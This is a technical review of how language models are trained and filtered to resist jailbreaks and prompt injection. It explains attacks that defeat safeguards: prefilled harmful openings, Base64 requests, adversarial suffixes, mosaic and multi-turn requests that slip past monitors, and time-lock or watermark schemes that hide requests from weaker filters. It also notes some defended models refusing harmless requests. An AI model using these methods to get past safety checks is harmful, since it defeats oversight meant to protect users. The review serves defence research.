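The DPO loss depends on the probability of each whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training can therefore make a harmful answer a thousand times less probable by lowering only the probability of its first token. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment and reports signs of it in Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open models.

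Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much these words mattered, Qi and colleagues supplied the opening of each answer for the base version of the model, which had no safety training. Without a supplied opening, the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, compared with 2.1% when its answers had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". In ordinary text, detailed help rarely follows an apology, so a model that has learned only to apologise will usually finish the refusal.

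Qi and colleagues also compared the chat and base models' predictions at each point in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards, so if something gets the chat model past its usual opening, what follows is close to what the base model would write. The chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57.0% of the time when the first 40 were.

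Safety-trained models can fail to recover once a response has a harmful opening, and part of the cause is the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then change their minds. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model writes, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change the early tokens. A base model already continues a given opening consistently, so training has little to correct in the later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise traces the problem to a training signal concentrated in the early tokens.

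Qi and colleagues tried training on the missing cases, using 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. The refusal came at the start in half of the training draws and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens in the other half. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its original answers. The attack success rate with 40 harmful tokens in place fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, but an automated suffix search still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The retrained model won 49.5% of comparisons with an older model's answers, against 51.8% before retraining, so it lost little usefulness.

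Later work has made refusals deeper in other ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented the preference training in stages and measured about three times as much suppression of unsafe tokens as with standard DPO. The effect persisted between tokens 20 and 100, although the measurement stopped at token 128. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the model's internal state still separates harmful answers from harmless ones far into a response. The difference becomes clear when software inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Shallow refusals may therefore occur because the model fails to use information it already has.

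Shallowness also helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harful question-and-answer pairs, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. The updates affected the first few tokens of the model's responses most. After a full run, the rate was 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, but 4.6% with a modified training objective that limits changes to the first five tokens. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose this objective on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary one.

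*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still describes deep alignment as an open challenge and proposes starting safety training during pretraining instead of adding it all afterwards.

### Conflicting aims and gaps in coverage

Shallow refusals explain why a model continues a harmful answer, but not why it starts one. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give two reasons for this in *Jailbroken*. One is competing objectives, which arise because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict.

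For example, some jailbreaks include a harmless-looking instruction to begin the reply in a certain way. Training penalises the model for ignoring harmless instructions, so it tends to comply, and an enthusiastic opening then makes a refusal unlikely. When Wei and colleagues changed the requested opening to a plain greeting, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. This is good evidence that the opening caused the failure, because the harmful request stayed the same.

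The other reason is mismatched generalisation, meaning gaps in what safety training covers. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 could read requests in Base64, probably because their pretraining data included it, but developers had probably not trained them to refuse harmful requests in that format. Both reasons were hypotheses about models whose training data is secret, but attacks that Wei and colleagues based on these hypotheses succeeded on all 32 harmful prompts in a set drawn from the companies' own safety testing.

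Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train for, so increasing the model's size doesn't remove them. A larger model also learns more languages, codes and formats, so the coverage gap may widen unless safety training expands to cover them. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This applies to input filters too, since a small filter may be unable to process a request that the main model can.

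The coverage gap has persisted. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training. Developers have since tried to narrow the gap by generating attacks during training. They have also tried to resolve conflicts between objectives by training the model to follow a fixed order of priority.

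### Searching for attacks during training

Adversarial training repeatedly finds inputs that the current model handles badly and trains the model on them. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in T(x)}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

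The inner part is the attack, which searches the permitted changes *T*(*x*) to an input *x* for the change $\delta$ that gives the model $f_\theta$ the highest loss *L*, meaning the one that leads it furthest from the right answer *y*. The outer part is the defence, which adjusts the weights to make that highest loss as low as possible. The search has to continue throughout training because each update to the weights can make old attacks ineffective and open up new ones.

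The method comes from image recognition, where the inner search takes little computation. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, and the gradient shows which way to move all of them at once, so one to five gradient calculations are enough. Text can't be changed in such small steps because it is made of discrete tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. The gradient can help identify promising substitutions, but the search program still has to try a great many. The suffix search that Jain and colleagues used as their reference attack took 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimated that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

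Early attempts at adversarial training for language models did little good. A method called R2D2 was the first to improve robustness against several attacks, and it saved computation by updating its adversarial suffixes only every few training steps. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, models trained with R2D2 also learned to refuse many harmless requests because their grammar resembled that of the harmful training examples. Earlier tests missed this because they measured usefulness without the chat format used for real users' prompts.

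Xhonneux and colleagues slightly disturb the tokens' embeddings instead of changing the words, so the gradient can guide the search as it does for images. The training loss then does three things:

- It makes a fixed refusal more probable under attack.
- It makes the harmful answer less probable under the same attack.
- It keeps the answers to ordinary prompts useful, without which the model may learn to refuse everything.

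A second version drops the third part and compares the model with a frozen reference, as DPO does. Both versions needed 299 times less computation than R2D2 for the whole training run.

Users enter text and can't perturb embeddings directly, so training a model against perturbed embeddings only helps if it also protects against attacks in words. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it protected models against an automated suffix search and two methods that write more natural jailbreaks. They tested only 40 harmful requests per attack, on models of at most seven billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about much larger systems.

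### Defences inside the model

Latent adversarial training attacks a language model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, rather than its prompt. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) divides the model into an early part *f* and a later part *g* and adds a limited disturbance $\delta$ between them, so the output for a prompt $x$ becomes $g(f(x)+\delta)$. The attacker searches for a disturbance that makes a harmful answer more likely, and training teaches the model to give the paired harmless answer anyway. One disturbance may imitate the effect of many prompts, including prompts no one has thought of. But some disturbances may correspond to no possible prompt, and resisting those uses up training effort.

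*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) builds circuit breakers into a model by fine-tuning it on two sets of text. On harmful text, training pushes the activations away from those of the original model, until the two point in unrelated directions. On ordinary text and refusals, training keeps the activations close to the originals. If the model starts to write something harmful, its activations change so much that it can't continue sensibly, whichever prompt led it there, so the defence doesn't need to search for attacks. This can happen in the middle of an answer, so the defence doesn't depend on a refusal in the first few tokens either.

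Leaving the refusals out of the second set, the text to preserve, made the model more robust but less capable. The same paper compares circuit breakers with a probe that reads the activations and halts the answer when it detects harm. The probe leaves the weights unchanged, whereas circuit breakers change what the model can produce. However, the original robustness claims were too strong. Schwinn (2024) broke the defended models every time with improved attacks on their embeddings in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

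### Ranking instructions

An instruction hierarchy is a rule about whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the order that OpenAI uses, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, tool. The system message comes from the model's provider, the developer message from the company that builds a product on the model, and tool messages contain material such as search results.

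The rule is defined using sets of acceptable answers. The model starts with every possible answer and works through the instructions in order of priority. Each instruction narrows the set to the answers that satisfy it, unless none do, in which case it has no effect. Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, a structured data format, the user wants the word "kiwi" included, and a web page contains an instruction to write plain prose. The model should write JSON that contains "kiwi" and ignore the web page's instruction.

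A model trained on conflicting instructions can learn the wrong lesson, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. The training tasks are therefore easy apart from the conflict, and a short computer program can grade each one. While the main model trains, an attacker model without safety guardrails writes a conflicting message, tests it on the current version, reads the grade and revises the message, within a fixed budget. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing these counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model's average helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

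None of the training tasks involve real jailbreaks, because a simple program can't grade those. Even so, the training reduced GPT-5-Mini's unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when its system message contained a safety policy. Adaptive human attackers still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. Scores for conflicts between system and developer messages did not improve, and users' preference scores dropped slightly.

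Read literally, the rule also has a gap, because it would let an AI agent follow an instruction on a web page to recommend a certain brand of pan if no higher instruction rules this out.

### Reasoning about a policy

Developers increasingly write down what counts as harmful and train the model to reason about these rules before it answers. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model first writes responses with the relevant policy in its prompt and refers to the policy in its reasoning. OpenAI then trains the model on those responses without the policy in the prompt, so that the model has to recall the rules. Reinforcement learning further rewards responses that comply with the policy.

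OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training on a large and varied set of cases that apply the principles of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Anthropic also trains its models towards a written constitution. A model that can apply a principle may handle requests unlike any of its training examples, which would reduce mismatched generalisation. Reasoning about how the principles apply takes time and computing power on each request, so this kind of training loses some of refusal training's speed advantage over input layers.

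Reasoning first also changes where the safety decision occurs. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation, then a decision, then the reply. The effect of the training was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision, rather than concentrated in the first few tokens. The paper concludes that this removes the single weak point of shallow alignment. But overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so the decision remains an obvious target for anyone who can write into the model's output.

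### Separating instructions from data

Training can also teach a model to take no orders at all from certain parts of its input. Marking relies on the system prompt for this, whereas *StruQ* (2024) trains the model on the marks themselves. The method has two components:

1. A front end puts the developer's instruction and the untrusted data in separate fields, with reserved markers between them. It deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't fake the end of the data field.
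2. A form of fine-tuning called structured instruction tuning starts from a base model and teaches it to follow instructions only in the instruction field. Some training examples have an extra instruction hidden in the data, and the correct answer ignores it.

StruQ is both an input transformation and a training-time measure, and it needs both parts. Training teaches the model to treat the markers as special, while cleaning the input stops an attacker from writing those markers into a web page to start a new instruction field. The front end only searches for a few known strings, so it is more dependable than a filter that must recognise attacks by their meaning. However, it can't help if the trained model obeys an instruction that stays inside the data field.

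*SecAlign* (2024) replaced supervised examples with preference learning, and *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes a complete training method for models that already follow instructions. One training example might ask for a summary of a soup recipe, and another for a translation of a letter.

1. The developer inserts the translation task, along with its letter, at a random position in the soup recipe.
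2. The original model answers the summary request with the clean recipe. This becomes the preferred answer.
3. The original model answers the translation request on its own. This becomes the rejected answer.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the summary when it receives the contaminated recipe.

Planting each task at a random position stops the model from learning a shortcut such as ignoring the end of every document. The model writes both answers itself, so they have the same style, and the training changes little except which instruction the model follows. The training doesn't require a list of suspicious phrases, and the planted tasks are harmless.

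This strict separation of instructions from data suits an agent that summarises web pages. It works less well when a user forwards a colleague's email and asks the assistant to do what it says, because the assistant must then follow instructions in the data. The software must also assign each piece of text to a field, and training can't correct a wrong assignment.

### What developers train for now

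OpenAI has made the search for attacks a large part of its training. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for each valid attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT‑Red to write prompt injections for training GPT‑5.6. The resulting model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct injections, though it had trained against that same attacker. Google DeepMind also runs automated attacks on Gemini because searching by hand is too slow as models change (Google DeepMind, 2025).

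To test for broader robustness, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, prompts from attackers whose work it had not used in training. Astra's card also reports improvements against these prompts. On a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns in the card that comparisons on its fixed jailbreak prompts put older models at a disadvantage, because attackers wrote those prompts to defeat those models.

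The remaining weakness is clearest when an attacker can try repeatedly. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with injections hidden in material for coding, tool use and computer use, and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, the chances per attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so its result may not be due entirely to training.

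A model can also become more robust against one threat and less robust against another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports Anthropic's best result to that date on an external prompt-injection benchmark. But the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. By contrast, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones.

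Anthropic fixes some safety faults through the model's input before correcting them in training. Safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai chat service improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Earlier in 2026, tests of Mythos 5 showed weaknesses in some areas of child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with them by updating the same system prompt, and left the correction in training to future releases.

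## What can be proved about each approach

Developers judge the training methods described above by testing them, and none comes with a proof that a certain kind of attack will fail. Two input layers have such proofs. SmoothLLM's proof covers suffixes that stop working after a few random changes, and erase-and-check's covers text of limited length added to a harmful request. A proof can rely on an input layer's effect on a prompt because the designer knows exactly what that effect is, but nobody can calculate how a large model will respond to every possible prompt.

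### SmoothLLM's guarantee

SmoothLLM makes *N* randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote on whether the answers are jailbroken. Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k*-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least *k* of the suffix's characters change, and succeeds otherwise. The earlier formula for 11 copies extends to any number, so the vote defeats the attack with probability

$$\sum_{j\geq N/2}\binom{N}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{N-j},$$

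where $\alpha$ is again the probability that a single copy defeats it. The assumption about *k* makes it possible to calculate $\alpha$. Suppose the prompt has *m* characters, *u* of them in the suffix, and the layer replaces *w* characters with random ones from an alphabet of *v*. The probability that exactly *i* of the replaced characters lie in the suffix is

$$h_i=\binom{u}{i}\binom{m-u}{w-i}\Big/\binom{m}{w}.$$

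(Robey and colleagues' version has *w* in place of *u* in the first bracket, which appears to be a slip.) A random draw sometimes picks the character that was already there, so the probability that at least *k* of those *i* characters really change is

$$c_i=\sum_{j=k}^{i}\binom{i}{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{v}\right)^{j}v^{-(i-j)}.$$

Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\alpha=\sum_{i\geq k}h_i\,c_i.$$

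The table applies these formulas to a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix. The layer replaces 10% of the characters, and the alphabet has 100 characters.

| Changes needed to defeat the attack (*k*) | One copy defeats it | A vote of 11 copies defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 57% | 67% |
| 12 | 24% | 3% |
| 25 or more | 0% | 0% |

The layer replaces 24 characters, on average ten of them in the suffix. It therefore almost always disables a suffix that breaks after six changes, but almost never one that needs 12.

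The defender can't look up *k* in advance because it depends on the attack. The proof also assumes a judge that always recognises a jailbroken answer, and it ignores any effect of SmoothLLM's changes to the request itself.

### Attacks that survive random changes

A persuasive story has no small *k*, because it stays readable despite typing errors. It also has no separate suffix, because the whole story is the attack. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and the outcome depends on how the model responds to a misspelt version of the story.

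In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested this on six open models with 100 jailbreaks, mostly from public sources and written in ordinary language. They predicted in advance that SmoothLLM would not lower the success rate. The average rose from 13.3% to 15.2%, and on Microsoft's Phi-4 the number of successful attacks rose from 24 to 38. They suggest that the errors disturbed wording that Phi-4 had learned to refuse. If so, damaging the request can help the attacker, which is the effect the proof leaves out. But they compared defended and undefended models 30 times without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the rise on Phi-4 could be chance.

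The assumption is too strict even for automated suffixes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed increasing numbers of characters in attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate fell steeply but levelled off above zero. For one combination of model and attack, it followed the curve

$$\text{success rate}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013.$$

They therefore call a suffix (*k*, ε)-unstable if it still works with probability at most ε after at least *k* of its characters change. With $h_i$ as above, the guarantee becomes a lower bound:

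$$\alpha\;\geq\;(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i\geq k}h_i.$$

The attack's success rate on the curve above drops below 5% at six changes. For the 240-character prompt, a copy has a 98% chance of at least six changes in the suffix, so it defeats the attack at least 93% of the time (0.95 × 0.98). Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest using ten copies to reach an overall target of 95%, though by their formula three would give over 98%.

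The tests also covered PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewording a request until one version works. Its success rate fell more slowly as *k* increased and levelled off higher, so the defender needs a larger *k* or has to accept a larger ε. The defender can't raise *k* indefinitely, because the layer must leave ordinary prompts readable.

The relaxed guarantee is more realistic, but its ε comes from attacks already measured. It also treats an average over many suffixes as if it held for each one. Suppose 5% of suffixes survived any change and the rest survived none. The average would be 5%, and according to the formula, extra copies would reduce failures almost to zero. But those 5% would win every vote, however many copies the layer made. The bound is therefore best read as an estimate for attacks like those tested, on models of about seven billion parameters, by an attacker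 who doesn't adapt to the altered copies.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general theoretically, and designers can use this analysis to evaluate other ways of altering the copies. They presumably still need to estimate how often one altered copy defeats an attack.

### Erase-and-check's guarantee

Erase-and-check doesn't require the attack to be fragile. It runs a filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for harmful prompts *P* from any collection *H* and any added text *a* of up to *d* tokens,

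$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}\big[\text{EC}(P+a)\big]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}\big[F(P)\big].$$

*F* is the filter's output and EC is the output of the whole procedure, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The left side is the share of harmful prompts that the procedure blocks after an attacker has added text, and the right side is the share that the filter recognises without the added text. One of the shortened versions is always the original prompt, so the procedure can't do worse on the attacked prompts than the filter does on the plain ones.

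A defender can therefore calculate the guarantee without running any attacks. The filter built on Llama 2 recognised 92% of 520 plain harmful requests, so the procedure detects at least 92% of them when any text within the limit is added. The smaller DistilBERT filter recognised all 120 of its test requests, but its true miss rate could still be about 2.5%. It was also trained on other requests from the same collection, so it could miss more requests that differ in style or subject.

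The guarantee covers harmful prompts that an attacker disguises as safe, but not safe prompts that an attacker makes look harmful. Kumar and colleagues reason that users won't try to get their own prompts rejected. This is fair for jailbreaks, but someone who can plant text in another person's document might want a filter to block that document.

A suffix of up to 20 tokens needs only 21 checks, but even a few scattered tokens need far more. If an attacker may scatter up to three tokens anywhere in what becomes a 50-token prompt, the procedure must try every way of removing up to three:

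$$\binom{50}{0}+\binom{50}{1}+\binom{50}{2}+\binom{50}{3}=1+50+1{,}225+19{,}600=20{,}876.$$

Covering three scattered tokens takes about a thousand times as many checks as covering 20 at the end. Covering six scattered tokens would take about 18 million checks.

The extra checks also make it more likely that a harmless prompt is blocked. If each check had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of flagging a harmless prompt, 21 checks would block 0.2% of harmless prompts and 20,876 would block 88%. In practice the errors are far from independent, because the shortened versions are so similar. When the procedure erased up to six scattered tokens and used the DistilBERT filter, it wrongly blocked only one of 120 safe prompts.

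Many real jailbreaks are too long for the guarantee to cover. Those in Pratap and colleagues' tests averaged about 400 tokens, while Kumar and colleagues tested suffixes of up to 30 tokens. When Pratap and colleagues erased 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt from the end, the success rate was 13.16% each time. Deleting the end of a role-play prompt leaves the role-play at the start. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such prompts don't meet its conditions.

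### Harm that a filter cannot see

Erase-and-check relies on a filter to recognise plain harmful requests, and SmoothLLM relies on a judge to recognise harmful answers. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that no filter can do this reliably for every text. It distinguishes syntactic censorship, which judges the form of a text, from semantic censorship, which judges its meaning. Semantic censorship can be undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right verdict on every input in a finite time. For example, a prompt or an answer can contain a computer program, and no general method can work out what every possible program will do.

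Undecidability is a weaker limit in practice than it sounds, because real prompts have a maximum length and a filter can block anything it can't assess within a few seconds. It rules out a filter that is always right, but a filter can still be right most of the time and cautious otherwise. That caution causes more false positives, particularly for users who send code or unusual formats.

The paper's other argument does not rely on undecidability. In what it calls mosaic prompting, a user combines several permissible answers into something impermissible. A filter that sees one request at a time can stop this only by refusing at least one of the harmless requests involved, whoever makes it. The same limit applies to a safety-trained model that judges each request separately.

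A monitor that reads the whole conversation has more to go on. Pratap and colleagues built one from a classical rule for detecting a change as quickly as possible. After turn *i*, the monitor updates a running total,

$$G_i=\max(0,\;G_{i-1}+\ell_i),$$

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The number $\ell_i$ is positive if the latest turn looks more typical of a harmful conversation than of a harmless one. For a given rate of false alarms, the rule has a proof that it keeps the worst-case delay as short as possible. The proof assumes that turns in an attack raise the total on average.

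One test used 6,000 conversations that spread a harmful task over four turns, with a monitor that added up how harmful each turn looked. Attacks succeeded in 2,526 of the conversations, and the monitor flagged only 12% of those, compared with 15% of the conversations in which no attack succeeded. Each turn looked too innocent for the total to build up. Half the conversations used a simple keyword scorer, so a better scorer might improve the result. But no conversation monitor can add up requests that a user spreads over several accounts.

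### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter usually has to use much less compute than the model behind it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no such filter can work, because an attacker can write prompts that only the model has time to decode.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter multiplies two secret primes *p* and *q* to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and asks for

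$$s=r^{2^t}\bmod n,$$

the remainder when $r^{2^t}$ is divided by *n*. A solver has to square *r*, square the result, and so on *t* times. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The setter can use the secret primes to replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which is much smaller. With primes 7 and 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the exponent 1,024 becomes 4, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. Someone who doesn't know the primes gets to 16 after ten squarings.

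Ball and colleagues use the puzzle as follows:

1. The attacker sets a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request with the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The attacker gets a small language model to write an ordinary prompt. Such a model normally uses random numbers to choose its tokens, and the attacker supplies the bits instead. The prompt looks just like the small model's other writing.
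3. The main model works backwards from the tokens to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it could tell these prompts from ordinary ones anyway, it would have found a shortcut through the puzzle, which the proof assumes is impossible.

The filter must therefore let the attack through or block ordinary prompts along with it.

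Another of their theorems covers filters that may rewrite a prompt, as a paraphrasing layer does. It replaces the puzzle with a watermark, a pattern in the choice of words that only someone with a secret key can detect. The attacker puts the watermark in an innocent-looking prompt, and the model gives a harmful answer whenever it detects one. If the watermark survives every edit the filter is allowed to make, rewriting the prompt does not stop the attack. The attacker and the model must share the key, and the theorem does not cover a paraphraser that changes the text more than the watermark can withstand.

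The models in these proofs are artificial, since someone has to build the decoding procedure into them. A company has no reason to do this to its own model, but a company filtering inputs to an untrusted supplier's model can't rule it out. In the full version of the puzzle proof, the hidden message is also very short, so it can only indicate a request from a limited list already stored in the model.

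A milder form of the problem occurs in real systems. For example, GPT-4 could read Base64 requests that a simpler filter might not. The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model fits small classifiers well, but not systems in which the main model checks its own input. The theorems also don't cover defences that can read the model's weights or activations.

The puzzle proof also depends on an unproved assumption, that nobody can shorten the squarings without knowing the primes. An efficient way to factor *n* would break this assumption, and a powerful enough quantum computer would provide one. A method that only factors numbers of a certain size, such as 1,024 bits, would not break it, because the attacker can choose larger primes. Faster algorithms for other hard problems, such as the logic problem 3-SAT, matter only if they also speed up factoring or repeated squaring. Researchers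 have built time-lock puzzles on a different problem that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues have not extended their proof to those. In one variant, which needs no unproved assumption, the attacker and the model share a secret key as long as the message and can use it to hide a single request from any filter, however powerful.

### Detecting an attack and resisting it

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting a tampered input is not much easier than handling it correctly. The theorem concerns classifiers, programs that assign labels, and attackers who alter an input slightly to get the wrong label. If a detector can handle every alteration up to a distance ε, it is possible to build a classifier that gives the right label despite any alteration up to ε/2.

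The new classifier labels an altered input by searching everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, then using that input's label. The search always succeeds because the original is within range. Any input it finds is at most ε from the original, so the detector would have rejected that input if its label were wrong.

The search can take impossibly long, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known, so those claims were probably false.

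The theorem works with different measures of distance, including, in principle, the number of tokens an attacker adds to a prompt. Erase-and-check resembles the search in the proof but is feasible because it looks only at deletions. Many jailbreaks, however, rewrite the whole prompt, and Kumar and colleagues point out that a jailbreaker doesn't need to keep the changes small. The theorem offers little guidance about large rewrites, but it is a reason to be sceptical of a filter that seems to catch nearly every small alteration of a kind no model can yet resist.

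### The limit on training

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, under its assumptions, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, there are prompts that bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes a harmful behaviour rare without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Treat the model as a mixture of a safe persona and a harmful one, with a weight of one in a million on the harmful persona. Suppose each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely to come before the harmful persona's writing as before the safe persona's. After *n* such sentences, the odds of the harmful persona are

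$$\frac{0.000001}{0.999999}\times 2^{n}.$$

After 20 sentences the harmful persona is slightly more likely than the safe one, and after 30 its probability is about 99.9%. If training made the harmful persona a thousand times less likely at the start, an attacker would need only ten more sentences.

Real models nearly meet the condition about rare behaviour. A language model gives every token some probability, so training can make a harmful answer extremely unlikely but not impossible, unless the software that selects tokens discards the least likely ones. It is less clear that a real model behaves like a fixed mixture of personas. The calculation above would not apply to a model that became more cautious as a suspicious prompt went on. An operator can also limit prompt length. The theorem proves that harmful prompts exist, but not that an attacker can find them.

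The paper cites jailbreaks that got ChatGPT to adopt a malicious persona as a large-scale demonstration of its theorem. These jailbreaks are consistent with the theorem, but also with the simpler explanation that developers trained the model towards conflicting aims.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a different kind of limit, on what any alignment algorithm can achieve with a given base model and reward. It assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. Developers can use such a limit to judge whether a better algorithm is worth looking for, but it doesn't identify attacks that a trained model will resist.

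Training can also support a guarantee that comes from preprocessing the input. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) bases its proof on randomly removing parts of the prompt, which suits text better than the numerical noise used in similar proofs for images. A practical weakness of smoothing is that the model has to answer a damaged prompt, so the method also fine-tunes the model to cope with the gaps.

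## Experiments with fixed sets of attacks

The guarantees for SmoothLLM and erase-and-check each cover one narrow kind of attack. Researchers use fixed sets of attacks to test defences against a wider range. In 2023, Jain and colleagues made one of the first comparisons between input preprocessing and a form of adversarial training, testing both against the same attack.

### Input layers and training side by side

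Jain and colleagues attacked two open chatbots, Vicuna and Guanaco, with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known automated search for adversarial suffixes. They ran GCG for 500 steps to produce 20-token suffixes, added these to requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the combined prompts.

| Model | Plain request succeeds | With suffix | With suffix, after paraphrasing |
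|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

After paraphrasing, Vicuna and Guanaco complied about as often as they did with harmful requests that had no suffix. Alpaca complied with almost any harmful request, so removing the suffix made little difference. The attack success rate on Alpaca fell to 88% only because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt. Paraphrasing therefore cancelled the advantage the suffix gave the attacker, and each model's training determined how many requests it then refused.

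The perplexity filter did even better against these suffixes. Across five models it let through at most 1% of the attacks, and the windowed version let through none.

Retokenisation was a weaker defence. When the tokeniser dropped 40% of its merges, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on a third model, Falcon. Vicuna also complied with 11% of plain harmful requests after retokenisation, up from 6%.

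To test safety training, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. Full adversarial training required too much computation, so they mixed human-written harmful prompts into ordinary training data, at a rate of one in five, and taught the model to refuse them. Attacks with a suffix still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. Plain harmful requests succeeded 89% of the time in the better of two versions, down from 95%. A stricter method, which also trained the model away from harmful answers, left it repeating words such as "cannot" in reply to most instructions.

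This result is weak evidence about adversarial training in general, because the model never saw an optimised suffix during training, and Xhonneux and colleagues later found a way to search for attacks with far less compute. The comparison does show that, in 2023, simple preprocessing stopped suffix attacks that computationally feasible safety training did not.

### What the 2023 defences cost, and how they held up

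Jain and colleagues measured quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older model. Paraphrasing reduced performance by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Retokenisation lowered Vicuna's win rate from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

The simple perplexity filter flagged an average of 6% of the harmless instructions, and the windowed filter 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2% to 16%, depending on which model calculated the perplexity.

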